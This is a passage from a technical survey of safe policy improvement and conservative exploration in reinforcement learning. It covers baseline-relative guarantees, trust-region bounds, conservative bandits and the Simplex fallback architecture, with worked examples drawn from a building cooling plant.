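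Pooling also made the worst runs worse. If an unlucky sample distorts one shared probability, the error spreads to every state that uses it. In three of the problems, some policies fell further below the baseline than SPIBB's did. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors reduced these losses while keeping the saving in data. All the losses stayed within the slack the theorem allows, but in the simulated taxi problem that slack was about 2,895, so staying within it is weak evidence of safety.

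### Adding an absolute limit

All these methods promise only a comparison with the baseline. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a limit that does not depend on the baseline. The engineer lists the states to avoid, such as a tripped chiller, and the states to reach, such as the end of the day. The method then works as follows:

1. It estimates every transition probability from the logs and puts an interval around it, so that all the intervals are correct together with a chosen probability.
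2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability within those intervals of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one, assuming the safest choices afterwards.
3. It bans every action whose risk of failure exceeds a threshold θ. The remaining actions form the shield.
4. It removes the banned actions from the baseline, divides their probability equally among the permitted ones, and runs SPIBB from this shielded baseline.

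With a shield in place, the guarantee of no worse performance is relative to the shielded baseline. Suppose the old controller averages 0.70, partly because it saves electricity by running the chillers close to their limits, and the owner allows a slack of 0.02. If the shield bans those actions and the shielded controller averages 0.66, a replacement that averages 0.65 meets the guarantee but misses the 0.68 that the owner asked for. An owner who wants both the shield and a guarantee relative to the original baseline has to compare the final policy with that baseline separately.

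The threshold also doesn't limit the risk that builds up over repeated actions, because the shield's risk estimate for each action assumes that the safest choices will follow. An action with a 5% chance of tripping a chiller passes a 20% threshold if the plant can be run safely afterwards. A controller that takes this action every hour trips a chiller on 71% of days. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding* leaves out past risk to keep the calculation tractable.

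The shield needs far less data than the performance theorem. With 25 states, four actions and four possible outcomes per action, about 1,800 logs of an action in a given state are enough to estimate each outcome's probability to within ±0.05, with at most a 10% chance that any interval is wrong. With 20 logs, the intervals are ±0.47, and every action in a state may exceed the risk threshold in the worst case. In such states, the implementation keeps the least risky actions, but the guarantee assumes that at least one action meets the threshold.

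In tests on four benchmarks, with 1,000 runs each, shielding helped most when data were scarce. On the largest benchmark, a simplified Pac-Man game with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. Part of this advantage comes from extra information, since the shielded methods knew which states were unsafe and which transitions were possible. Every unsafe state also carried a negative reward, so avoiding danger usually meant scoring well. The two goals conflict in the cooling example, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding* acknowledges that its shield can block profitable actions that carry a small risk.

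### When the baseline or the state is unknown

The shielding experiments also estimated the baseline from the action counts in the logs, as an engineer must when the old decisions came from human operators. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* proves that this adds

(2R / (1 − γ)) × √( (3|X||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N )

to the slack and 2δ′ to the failure probability, where R is the largest reward and N is the number of logged episodes. The added slack covers the gap between the true baseline and the estimated one, while the original theorem covers the gap between the estimated baseline and the new policy.

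In the 25-state example, with δ′ = 1%, the total failure probability rises from 5% to 7%. If no single reward exceeds 0.05, which keeps returns within 1, about 64,000 episodes are enough to limit the added slack to 0.1. In the grid, where reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 in one step, the same formula gives 25 million episodes. The proof also treats the estimated baseline as if it had generated the logs, on the grounds that the logs are more likely under the estimated baseline than under the true one. This argument is plausible but not a full derivation. In the reported experiments, performance was only slightly lower with an estimated baseline than with a known one.

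The counts so far are for problems with few states, all of which the controller can observe. A plant described by ten on-off variables has 1,024 states, but if the next value of each variable depends on only three of the others, the engineer can estimate ten tables, each with eight rows per action. Such models are called factored, and *More for Less* cites work by Simão and Spaan that uses this structure to reduce the data needed for safe policy improvement.

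Partial observation increases the amount of data required. If the controller cannot observe the heat stored in the concrete, it can use its recent history as the state. With 25 possible observations and four actions, including one previous observation and action turns 25 states into 2,500, and each receives on average a hundredth of the data. Simão and colleagues extended safe policy improvement to partially observed problems in 2023.

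## Limiting the size of each policy change

The data requirements above are high partly because the engineer has to justify the whole change from the old controller to the new one with one fixed log. An engineer who can run each new version and collect fresh data can instead change the policy in small steps, using each version as the baseline for the next.

### What a change is worth

The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the expected gain from taking that action once in state s and then returning to the baseline. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the difference between two policies is a discounted sum of advantages:

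performance(new) − performance(baseline) = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the states and actions are those that occur when the new policy runs. Researchers call this the performance difference lemma. To prove it, write each advantage A(sₜ, aₜ) as the expected value of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). In the discounted sum, the value of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. What remains is the new policy's return minus V(s₀), the baseline's expected return from the start.

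In a one-day episode with γ = 1, a controller whose 24 hourly choices have an average advantage of 0.001 therefore scores 0.024 more than the old one. But the engineer cannot calculate this sum of advantages in advance, because it depends on the states the new controller will visit, and the data come from states the old one visited. The usual estimate, called the surrogate, averages the new controller's advantages over the old controller's states.

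Suppose a new controller cools the building early each morning, which the old one almost never does. If the old controller runs the rest of the day, early cooling gains 0.02. In the afternoon, the new controller acts like the old one except when the building is pre-cooled, which it handles badly, losing 0.10. The old controller's data contain almost no pre-cooled afternoons, so the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.02, but switching completely to the new controller loses 0.08.

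Now suppose the new controller makes each decision with probability α, and the old one makes it otherwise. The morning gain then has probability α. The afternoon loss occurs only if the new controller makes both decisions, which has probability α². The expected change in the daily score is

0.02α − 0.10α²,

which is positive for any α below 0.2 and reaches its maximum of 0.001 at α = 0.1. The surrogate predicts the part proportional to α correctly and misses only the part proportional to α², so its error becomes negligible as the change gets smaller.

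### Mixing in a small share of a new policy

Kakade and Langford turned this observation into an algorithm called conservative policy iteration. It finds a promising target policy and mixes a fraction α of it into the current one, so that each action's new probability is (1 − α) times its old probability plus α times its probability under the target. Let 𝔸 be the target's average advantage over the states that the current policy visits, and let ε be the largest size, positive or negative, of the target's expected advantage in any single state. Then

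performance(new) − performance(old) ≥ (α / (1 − γ)) × ( 𝔸 − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ).

The proof generalises the cooling example. Until the target first chooses an action, the states have the same distribution as under the old policy, so the surrogate is right. After that, the proof uses the worst case for which states the system might be in. The probability that the target has acted at least once by step t is 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, which is small when α is small.

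The engineer picks α to keep the right side positive. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and returns are multiplied by 1 − γ so that performance has the same range, α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R). With γ = 0.95, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α is 1/800, so the target makes one decision in 800, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. If the engineer also knew that ε was no more than 0.2, they could raise α to about 0.8%, and the full formula would guarantee a gain of 0.0076. It would not guarantee any gain for α above 1.8%.

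These figures treat 𝔸 as known. The full algorithm estimates it from new trajectories in every round, mixes in the target only if the estimate is large enough, and otherwise stops. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update improves performance. For a tolerance of 0.1, two actions, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 360,000 trajectories per round. The constant in Kakade and Langford's proof would halve this number, but it does not match the inequality they apply. At one trajectory a day, the first round would take almost a thousand years. The worst-case gain from an update is 0.00014.

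This explains why the grid experiment by Thomas and colleagues was too short for the method to make even one policy change. They point out that Kakade and Langford's analysis was meant to show how the algorithm scales to large problems, not to certify individual updates. Kakade's later thesis gives part of the required number of trajectories only up to an unspecified constant.

The guarantee also depends on where the trajectories begin. Kakade and Langford assume that the engineer can restart the system in states drawn from a chosen distribution, so that the algorithm also learns about states the current policy rarely reaches. Performance then improves on average over those starting states. If the engineer starts half of the simulated days in a heatwave, the policy may improve on that mixture but get worse on real days. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that an update can't, in general, improve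 both averages. An owner who wants a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee therefore needs trajectories that start as real days do, even if learning is slower.

Safe policy iteration, which Pirotta and colleagues proposed in 2013, allows larger steps by accounting for how much the target differs from the current policy. The proof for conservative policy iteration counts every decision by the target as a departure, even when both policies would have chosen the same action. If the two policies disagree on at most 10% of decisions in each state, mixing in a share α of the target changes at most 0.1α of the decisions. One version of safe policy iteration chooses a separate share for each state. The later journal version, *Safe Policy Iteration*, explains the common principle that one policy's action values predict another's performance well if the two visit similar states, as similar policies do.

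Both methods are hard to apply to large problems. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that neither has a version that keeps its guarantee for every update when a neural network or other approximation replaces a table of values. Approximation errors can make the policy worse even with unlimited data.

### A bound for any small change

Neural-network policies do not mix easily, because the average of two networks' action probabilities is usually not something a single network of the same kind can represent. Schulman and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, therefore extended the bound from mixtures to any pair of policies:

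performance(new) ≥ surrogate − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)².

Here α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action. The surrogate is now the old policy's performance plus the predicted gain. With a total variation distance of at most α, the two policies can share their random draws so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α. One factor of α in the penalty comes from the chance that they chose different actions at an earlier step, and the other comes from the limit on how much the new policy can gain or lose in any one state.

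With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and α = 0.01, the penalty is

4 × 0.99 × 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 3.96.

The predicted gain from a change of this size is at most 2αε/(1 − γ) = 2, so the bound cannot guarantee any improvement at α = 0.01, however good the new policy is. A positive guarantee requires α below (1 − γ)/(2γ), or about 0.5%. Even with the best possible change in every state, the guaranteed gain from one update is at most 0.25, while the performance of two policies could differ by 100.

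In principle, an algorithm could choose each update by maximising the surrogate minus the penalty. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) explains why performance could then never fall. Keeping the old policy incurs no penalty, so for that policy the surrogate minus the penalty equals its current performance. The maximum is therefore at least that high, and the new policy's true performance is at least as high as the maximum. This argument assumes that the algorithm knows the surrogate and ε exactly.

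### What a tuned limit gives up

Steps this small would make learning extremely slow, so practical algorithms replace the penalty with a limit that the user tunes. Trust region policy optimisation maximises the surrogate subject to a cap on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (2023) describes how this cap applies to the average divergence over states, whereas the theorem uses the maximum. An average of 0.01 can mean no change on 99% of visits and a divergence of 1 on the remaining 1%, and the new policy may visit the states where it changed much more often than the old one.

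*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives what the average cap still guarantees. The old policy satisfies the cap and has a predicted gain of zero, so the policy that maximises the surrogate has a predicted gain of at least zero. The loss is then at most

(2γε / (1 − γ)²) × √(K/2),

where K is the cap and ε is now the largest size of the new policy's expected advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and K = 0.01, the permitted loss is about 1,400. The performance difference lemma alone limits the loss to 100, so the result adds nothing at these settings.

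*Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization* (2023) replaces the maximum total variation with the average and derives a bound it describes as tighter than the 2015 bound. The new bound requires every state to have at least a minimum probability of being the starting state. Its penalty includes an unspecified constant, so an engineer cannot use the bound to calculate a safe step.

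Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler and widely used successor, discourages large policy changes without explicitly capping them. Its objective gives no extra reward for pushing the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities outside a band, such as 0.9 to 1.1. The ratio can still leave the band, because updates that improve the policy in one state also change the network's output in others.

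A tuned limit does not guarantee that each new policy is no worse than the last. The algorithm also estimates advantages from samples without accounting for the error in those estimates, so an update can make the policy worse even if its size is within the theorem's range. Support for a particular setting comes from its results in experiments. The theory still influences new designs. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), on training language models, and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) both start from the 2015 bound.

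### Limiting a cost as well

The performance difference lemma holds for any quantity that adds up over time, so it applies to a separate cost as well as to the reward. Achiam and colleagues used this in 2017 in constrained policy optimisation. Each update maximises the predicted reward, subject to a cap on the KL divergence and a limit on the predicted cost. The true cost can exceed the predicted cost because the new policy visits different states, but by at most the amount in the formula above, with ε now measuring cost advantages.

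Suppose the building incurs a cost of 1 for every hour above a temperature limit. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. If ε is 1 and the KL cap is 0.01, the formula allows the total to exceed its limit by up to 1,400 after one update, so the guarantee gives no protection. Reducing this possible excess to 1 would require a cap of about five billionths. As with rewards, a user who sets the cap at a practical level relies on experiments to show that costs stay acceptable.

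The constraint is useful even without a tight bound, because it stops the algorithm from deliberately sacrificing too much comfort for reward. If electricity savings are worth more in the score than an hour of discomfort, an algorithm that maximises only the score will accept the discomfort. With the constraint, it has to look for ways to save electricity that are not predicted to break the temperature limit too often.

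### Policies trained in a learned world model

The bounds so far assume that the engineer evaluates the policy in the real system. To save data, many algorithms also learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward, and use it to improve the policy. The network usually works with a compressed representation of each observation. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) study how much a policy can change before such a model becomes unreliable.

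They identify two ways an update can go wrong. The model may be inaccurate in states that the current policy rarely visits, so a policy that looks good in the model may lead to those states often. The representation may also merge states that differ only in the results of actions the current policy seldom takes. In a version of their example, the network represents two situations identically, though one occurs 90% of the time and the other 10%. An untried action earns 2 in the common situation and loses 20 in the rare one. If the algorithm tries the action a few times, it will probably encounter only the common situation and adopt the action in both, losing 0.2 on average.

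One way to limit a policy change is to keep the ratio between each action's new and old probabilities between 2 − C and C, where C is slightly above 1. If the states and actions are finite, the advantages are known exactly and the data cover every state, repeated updates of this kind provably never lower performance and converge to the best policy.

A second theorem covers policies that the algorithm improves inside the model. It states that

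true gain ≥ gain in the model − ζ,

where

ζ = T × (L_R/γ + K_V L_P) × ( 1/(1/c − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ).

T is the average episode length, L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and transitions, K_V measures how sharply values can change between similar states in the model, and c is the largest probability ratio in the update. The errors are averaged over the states that the current policy visits, so this theorem, unlike SPIBB's, does not require a minimum count for every state and action. But c has to be below 1/γ, or about 1.01 when γ = 0.99. A ratio limit of 1/γ keeps the total variation within (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is exactly where the 2015 bound can no longer certify an improvement.

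The slack is large even for an accurate model. Take the cooling plant with 24 hourly decisions and a reset, so that T = 25, and let γ = 0.99 and c = 1.005. Suppose the model predicts transitions perfectly and its reward predictions are off by 0.0001 an hour on average, when the hourly reward can be as high as 0.042. These errors add up to at most 0.0025 a day under the old controller, but the formula gives a slack of about 0.76, which is more than the old controller's score of 0.70. Reducing the slack to 0.02 would require an average reward error below 0.000003.

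In practice, the engineer also has to estimate the model's errors from data. Delgrange and colleagues give a version of the theorem for this case, and their version requires a finite set of compressed states. With the same settings, keeping the slack added by sampling error below 0.02 with 95% confidence requires about 45 trillion logged decisions under the condition in their proof, or about five billion years of data at one decision an hour.

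### Deep SPI in a maze and in Atari games

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, modifies PPO by subtracting the model's prediction errors from the advantages before clipping, so that training the representation is less likely to push the policy outside the permitted range. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the range strictly would be much harder.

They first tested DeepSPI in a maze with two branches, which the agent enters with probabilities of 80% and 20%. At the end of either branch, moving right is safe. Moving up brings a large reward in the common branch and a much larger loss in the rare one. PPO's network gave the two end cells the same representation, and its agent learned to always move right, which earned about 4.8. DeepSPI's network distinguished the cells, and its agent earned about 8 by moving up only in the common branch. Moving up in both would have earned about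 −1.1. These are medians over ten runs, and the clipping range in this experiment satisfied the theorem's limit on C.

The larger test used randomised versions of 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game. DeepSPI had better overall scores than PPO and than DeepMDP, which trains a similar world model but does not restrict how training that model changes the policy. DeepSPI also predicted transitions more accurately than DeepMDP, though their accuracy in predicting rewards did not differ significantly. Training DeepSPI took about 62 minutes per run, compared with 17 for PPO and 60 for DeepMDP, so the world model accounts for most of the extra time.

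Delgrange and colleagues say DeepSPI keeps its theoretical guarantees in these games, but their settings do not support this. They used a clipping range of 0.1, which corresponds to C = 1.1, while the theorems on world models require C below about 1.01 at their discount factor of 0.99. The Atari results are therefore evidence that the method learns well, but they do not include a count of how often an update made a policy worse. A variant, DreamSPI, trained its policy entirely on trajectories generated by the world model, the use that the improvement theorem addresses most directly. It made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of the methods that learned from real play.

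## Exploring while staying close to the baseline's reward

Limiting the size of each policy change does not cap the reward a building loses while its controller learns. The controller has to try an unfamiliar setting to find out whether it is better, and that setting might yield no reward. A learner that has to explore therefore cannot be guaranteed to always keep its total reward at or above the baseline's, since a bad first experiment would put it below.

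In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) weaken the guarantee by letting the learner fall short of the baseline by a fixed fraction, α. At every moment, the learner's total expected reward so far must be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned. In their example, a company testing new versions of its website cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point, so α = 0.1. With α = 0, learning could not start, because running the baseline would earn exactly the required amount and leave no surplus to risk.

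### Saving up for an experiment

Wu and colleagues study a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the learner repeatedly chooses among several actions and no choice affects what happens later. The conservative budget is the reward the learner has earned above the required share of the baseline's reward.

Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and α = 0.1, so the learner must average at least 0.45. Each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget. A round with an untested action might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.45, so the learner needs nine baseline rounds for each trial. In the cooling plant, the old controller averages 0.70 a day and the owner requires 0.68. An ordinary day adds 0.02 to the budget and a day of experiment could reduce it by 0.68, so the owner needs 34 ordinary days for each day of experiment.

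The algorithm, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), repeats four steps in every round:

1. It computes a confidence interval for the average reward of each action from the results so far.
2. It picks the action with the highest upper limit. This is the optimistic choice, because an action has a high upper limit if it has done well or if the learner knows little about it.
3. It calculates what the budget would be after taking this action if every alternative, including the new one, were worth only its lower limit.
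4. If this pessimistic budget is zero or more, it takes the action. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals are correct simultaneously, and the learner then meets the requirement in every round. The requirement applies to the mean rewards of the chosen actions, so the rewards actually received can still fall below the required share by chance.

Step 3 makes the algorithm more cautious than the nine-to-one calculation suggests, because it also counts past trials at their lower limits. With four alternatives, δ = 5% and the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two interval formulas, an action that has averaged 0.6 keeps a lower limit of zero until its 102nd trial. Its first hundred trials therefore need about 900 baseline rounds, even though the action is better than the baseline. When the lower limit rises, the algorithm applies the new value to all the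 action's earlier trials, which frees some of the budget. After about 2,500 trials the limit reaches 0.45, and the action's trials no longer need baseline rounds to offset them.

### The price of caution

Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always taking the best action. For n rounds and K alternatives, Wu and colleagues prove that the regret of Conservative UCB grows no faster than

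√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and L is a factor that grows logarithmically with n. Ordinary UCB has the first term too. The second is the price of caution, and halving α doubles it.

A simpler approach plays the baseline until the budget could cover everything ordinary learning might lose, then starts to explore. This multiplies the ordinary regret by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. With four alternatives and a million rounds, the ordinary term is 2,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. Conservative UCB adds 80 to it, while the simpler approach raises it to 40,000. Conservative UCB does better because it explores whenever its budget allows, so it begins to identify the bad actions early.

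No algorithm can avoid this price entirely. If a learner meets the requirement whatever the alternatives are worth, then for some set of alternatives its expected regret is at least the larger of

K / ((16e + 8)αμ₀) and √(Kn) / √(16e + 8),

provided n is large enough. These match the two terms above apart from constants and the logarithmic factor. The limit applies even if the owner checks the total only once, at the end.

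Caution sacrifices less reward when the baseline is good, because each round spent on the baseline loses little. It sacrifices more when rewards have no fixed averages and could change in the most damaging way from round to round. The extra term in the bound for that case grows with 1/(αμ₀)², and Wu and colleagues do not know whether a better method could avoid this.

In the simulations, the baseline's average reward was 0.5 per round, one alternative's was 0.6 and three others' were 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as ordinary UCB. The detailed regret theorem is much less encouraging. At 10,000 rounds, its main term for the regret added by caution is over 5,000, although playing the baseline throughout would give a regret of only 1,000. This looseness matters less than in the theorems for SPIBB or for policy updates, where the permitted loss itself was loosely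 bounded. Here the limit on losses holds as stated, and the owner is unsure only of how long learning will take.

### Sharing information between actions

A website that chooses among thousands of advertisements cannot try each one many times on every kind of visitor. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) assume that the average reward is a weighted sum of known features of the action and the situation. Only the weights are unknown, so each trial also provides information about other actions. At each round, the algorithm keeps a set of possible weights consistent with the data. It takes the optimistic action only if the total reward would meet the requirement under the worst weights in that set.

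The limit on the number of baseline rounds does not grow with time, but it can be enormous. In one example, there are four features, α = 0.1, the baseline earns 0.5 and the best action earns 0.1 more. If the noise has standard deviation 1, δ = 0.1%, and the feature and weight vectors have length 2, the proof's limit is about 350 million baseline rounds.

The algorithm needed far fewer in simulation. Kazerouni and colleagues used 100 actions with four features each, made the tenth-best action the baseline, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. In the first 1,000 rounds, their algorithm never broke the requirement at any value of α they tried, while the ordinary algorithm broke it in a significant share of rounds, especially when α was small. Their algorithm followed the baseline at first, and its performance approached that of the ordinary algorithm over 40,000 rounds.

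### Wasting less of the budget

Much of the extra regret from the baseline constraint comes from using pessimistic reward estimates. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) gave Conservative UCB the true average rewards for its budget check, and its regret was almost the same as that of unconstrained UCB.

The first improvement on Conservative UCB is to count the rewards already received and subtract a single allowance for luck. Suppose the learner has tried four actions 100 times each and all have averaged 0.6. Conservative UCB counts no reward from these 400 trials, because each action's lower limit is still zero. But bad luck with one action tends to offset good luck with another, so the uncertainty in the total is smaller than the sum of the four separate uncertainties. With the same noise and δ = 5%, the joint allowance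 is about 124, so 116 of the 240 received can be counted. The 400 trials then need about 1,280 baseline rounds instead of 3,600.

The second improvement applies when the optimistic action is too risky. The original algorithm then returns to the baseline, although another action might fit within the budget and be worth learning about. Garcelon and colleagues instead choose the action with the highest upper limit among those that fit, provided that limit is above the baseline's reward.

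They compared the versions on 70 random problems with ten actions, over a million rounds and with α = 0.05. On the problem where the new method had its smallest advantage, the joint allowance alone cut regret by 43%, the new choice of action alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. In a test on real ratings of 40 jokes, where the algorithm had to learn a new user's taste, the new method had less than half the regret of the 2016 algorithm for linear problems. They proved a regret bound of the same order as before, improving only the constants.

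An owner may also check the total only occasionally, accepting that it may be too low between checks. With a check every 30 rounds, the learner can explore first and make up any shortfall with baseline rounds before the next check. In the example with a baseline of 0.5, it can make three trials immediately, because 27 baseline rounds would bring the total back to the required level even if all three trials earned nothing. When checks are far enough apart, the regret bound no longer includes the extra regret caused by caution.

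All these guarantees concern expected reward and allow a small probability of failure. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) gives a guarantee that holds with certainty for the reward actually received. Its algorithm adds up the rewards received so far and tries a new action only if the total would still meet the requirement after a trial with zero reward. After nine baseline rounds and one trial that happens to yield a reward of 1, the learner can make two more trials. Under the rule in Conservative UCB, that reward of 1 would not count toward the requirement.

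The certainty comes from Du and colleagues' assumption that the baseline gives a known constant reward, as a bank deposit does, though they say a known range is enough. The assumption is a poor fit for a cooling plant whose reward varies with the weather, because a run of hot days can lower the total even without exploration. Where the assumption fits, the regret added by caution does not grow with time. In Du and colleagues' simulations, their method also had lower regret than the earlier conservative algorithms.

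### When an experiment changes what comes next

Returning to the baseline always rebuilds the budget in a bandit, but it may not in a sequential problem. Suppose an experiment with the cooling plant leaves the concrete warm overnight. When the old controller takes over in the morning, the building is hotter than it would ever have been under that controller, and the day's reward is 0.60 instead of 0.70. Since the required reward is 0.68, the budget shrinks by 0.08 that day instead of growing by 0.02. A learner that checks only the immediate reward of an action will miss this effect.

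Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, first had to decide what to compare with the baseline's expected reward. They considered four possibilities:

| Quantity compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Long-run average reward of each policy used | Rejected: it can be far from what a policy earns in its first weeks |
| Rewards actually received | Rejected: even the best policy can fall short through bad luck |
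| Expected reward, averaged over every way the learning could have gone | Rejected: a single run of the algorithm does not provide a usable estimate |
| Expected reward of the sequence of policies that the learner actually ran | Adopted: the learner can bound it from its own data |

The CUCRL2 algorithm divides time into stretches and runs one policy in each. At the start of a stretch, it uses all the data so far to find the policy that would be best under the most favourable plausible model. It then evaluates that policy under the least favourable plausible model. For every change of policy, it subtracts the most reward that could be lost by starting in a bad state. If the total meets the requirement, it runs the new policy, and otherwise it runs the baseline. Each stretch can be at most one step longer than the previous one, so the longest time the algorithm might be committed to a bad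 policy is known in advance.

The learner may have to follow the baseline more often here than in a bandit. Over T steps, the number of baseline steps can grow with √T instead of log T, although total regret still grows no faster than √T. If the system resets after every episode, the problem is much more like a bandit, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

The proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state from every other state. An experiment that permanently damages a chiller breaks this assumption, so the guarantee does not cover the experiments an owner would fear most. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

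CUCRL2 was tested on an inventory problem in which a manager orders stock each month to meet random demand. The baseline's average reward was 0.565 per step, and the best policy's was 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 met the requirement at every value of α tested. The unconstrained algorithm often violated it in the first 15,000 steps, mostly when α was small. But bad states are easy to recover from in this system. Starting the baseline in the worst state instead of the best lowers its total reward by 0.651, little more than one step's average reward. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about systems where recovery takes a long time. The implementation also re-evaluated past policies as new data arrived, which improves the estimates, but the regret proof does not cover this change.

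### A requirement for every episode

A cumulative requirement lets the learner do very badly on one day if it has built up enough extra reward over the previous month. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) instead require the expected reward of every episode to reach a fixed threshold, regardless of the reward from earlier episodes. The learner can explore only because the baseline's expected reward exceeds the threshold by a margin κ, which must be above zero. In the cooling plant, κ is the slack of 0.02.

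The main algorithm, StepMix, considers policies that follow the baseline for the first part of the day and an optimistic policy for the rest. It makes a pessimistic estimate of each candidate's value and finds the earliest handover whose estimate meets the threshold. To use up the remaining margin, it moves the handover one step earlier with some probability. If no candidate meets the threshold, it runs the baseline and collects more data.

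Suppose the learner knows that the baseline scores 0.70, spread evenly over 24 hours, and knows nothing about the alternatives. An untested setting in the last hour can lose at most that hour's 0.029, so StepMix can try such a setting with a probability of about 69%. Using untested settings for the whole day would be far too risky. StepMix therefore starts trying new settings in the evening and moves to earlier hours as the data accumulate.

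A second algorithm, EpsMix, randomly picks either the baseline or the optimistic policy each morning and runs it all day. If the optimistic policy might score zero, EpsMix can choose it on one day in 35 (2.9%). This is the same rate as under the cumulative requirement, but a random draw, rather than saved-up reward, decides when the optimistic policy runs. On days when EpsMix picks the optimistic policy, the expected score may be well below 0.68. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only on average over the draw, so an owner who wants protection every day needs StepMix.

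For both algorithms, regret over E episodes grows at the same rate as without the requirement, plus a fixed term for caution. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and a baseline that is Δ₀ worse than the best policy, StepMix's fixed term is

H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ),

apart from constants and logarithms. Take the cooling plant with 25 states, four actions and a best policy that scores 0.75. Li and colleagues let each step earn up to 1, so the daily scores have to be multiplied by 24, which makes κ 0.48 and Δ₀ 1.2. The fixed term is then about 94 million, equal to the loss from running the baseline for 78 million days. The daily guarantee would hold throughout, but the regret bound does not ensure that the building would improve within anyone's lifetime.

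Li and colleagues call the result near-optimal because the fixed term matches, up to a constant, a lower bound that Yang and colleagues derived in 2022 for the weaker cumulative requirement. But in the cooling example, the fixed term is about 45 times the corresponding term in the lower bound, and this ratio grows without limit as the margin approaches zero.

The experiments used random problems with five states, five actions and three steps per episode. Both algorithms reached the best policy without breaking the requirement at any of the baselines and thresholds tested, while an unconstrained algorithm broke it in the early episodes. A stricter threshold delayed learning, and a better baseline improved results throughout. Each setting had only ten runs, too few to check a small failure probability.

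A second test, on problems with four states and two actions, included two older algorithms, DOPE and OptPess-LP, that can handle any limit on expected cost per episode. DOPE began exploring before StepMix and EpsMix but ended with much higher regret. OptPess-LP ran the baseline for the entire test, so it met the requirement but learned nothing useful, which shows that a violation rate of zero is informative only alongside the regret.

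If nobody has written down the baseline policy, StepMix can start from one learned from old logs. The amount of data needed grows with H⁵SA/κ², so a narrow margin κ again requires a lot of data. With 5,000 or 8,000 logged episodes of three steps each, using the learned baseline made little difference to the results.

### Exploring without a model

CUCRL2 and StepMix both keep a table of estimated transition probabilities, which is impractical when a controller reads dozens of continuous sensors. At the end of their paper, Garcelon and colleagues ask whether a model-free algorithm, one that does not estimate these probabilities, could be conservative and still have regret that grows with √T.

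The learner can make the budget check without a model by using off-policy evaluation. It reweights past episodes to get a lower bound on the next policy's performance, and runs that policy only if the budget covers the difference between the bound and the requirement. This works with a neural-network policy as long as the learner records the probability of every action it takes. But the importance weights multiply over the day, so the bound is useful only for policies close to those already tried. For a very different policy, the lower bound soon falls to zero, and a single day's trial in the cooling plant would again need 34 days of savings.

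## Keeping the baseline as a fallback in a control system

The conservative algorithms choose a policy before it runs, so they must allow for the worst it could do until the next decision. An engineer who keeps the old controller connected can interrupt a bad policy before then. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* as a way to upgrade a control system while it is running. They demonstrated it on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

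### A switch that acts while recovery is still possible

A Simplex system has a trusted controller, which is simple and well understood, and a new one, which should perform better but is too complex to verify. At every step, a switch selects which controller's command reaches the plant.

The switch relies on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the trusted controller can keep the plant within its safety limits despite any disturbance of a stated size. Suppose the chilled water in the cooling plant must stay below 12°C. After a handover, the water may warm by up to 1.5°C before the trusted controller's extra cooling takes effect, so the recoverable region ends at 10.5°C. If the switch checks every five minutes and the water can warm by up to 0.4°C between checks, the trusted controller must take over once the water is above 10.1°C.

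The proof is by induction. The plant starts in the recoverable region. The switch accepts a command only if every state the command could lead to is also in the region. If it rejects the command, the trusted controller acts instead and, by definition, keeps the plant in the region. The plant therefore never leaves the region, whatever the new controller does. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the same rule, which is to reject any command that might lead to instability and allow all others, even if nobody can tell whether they are correct.

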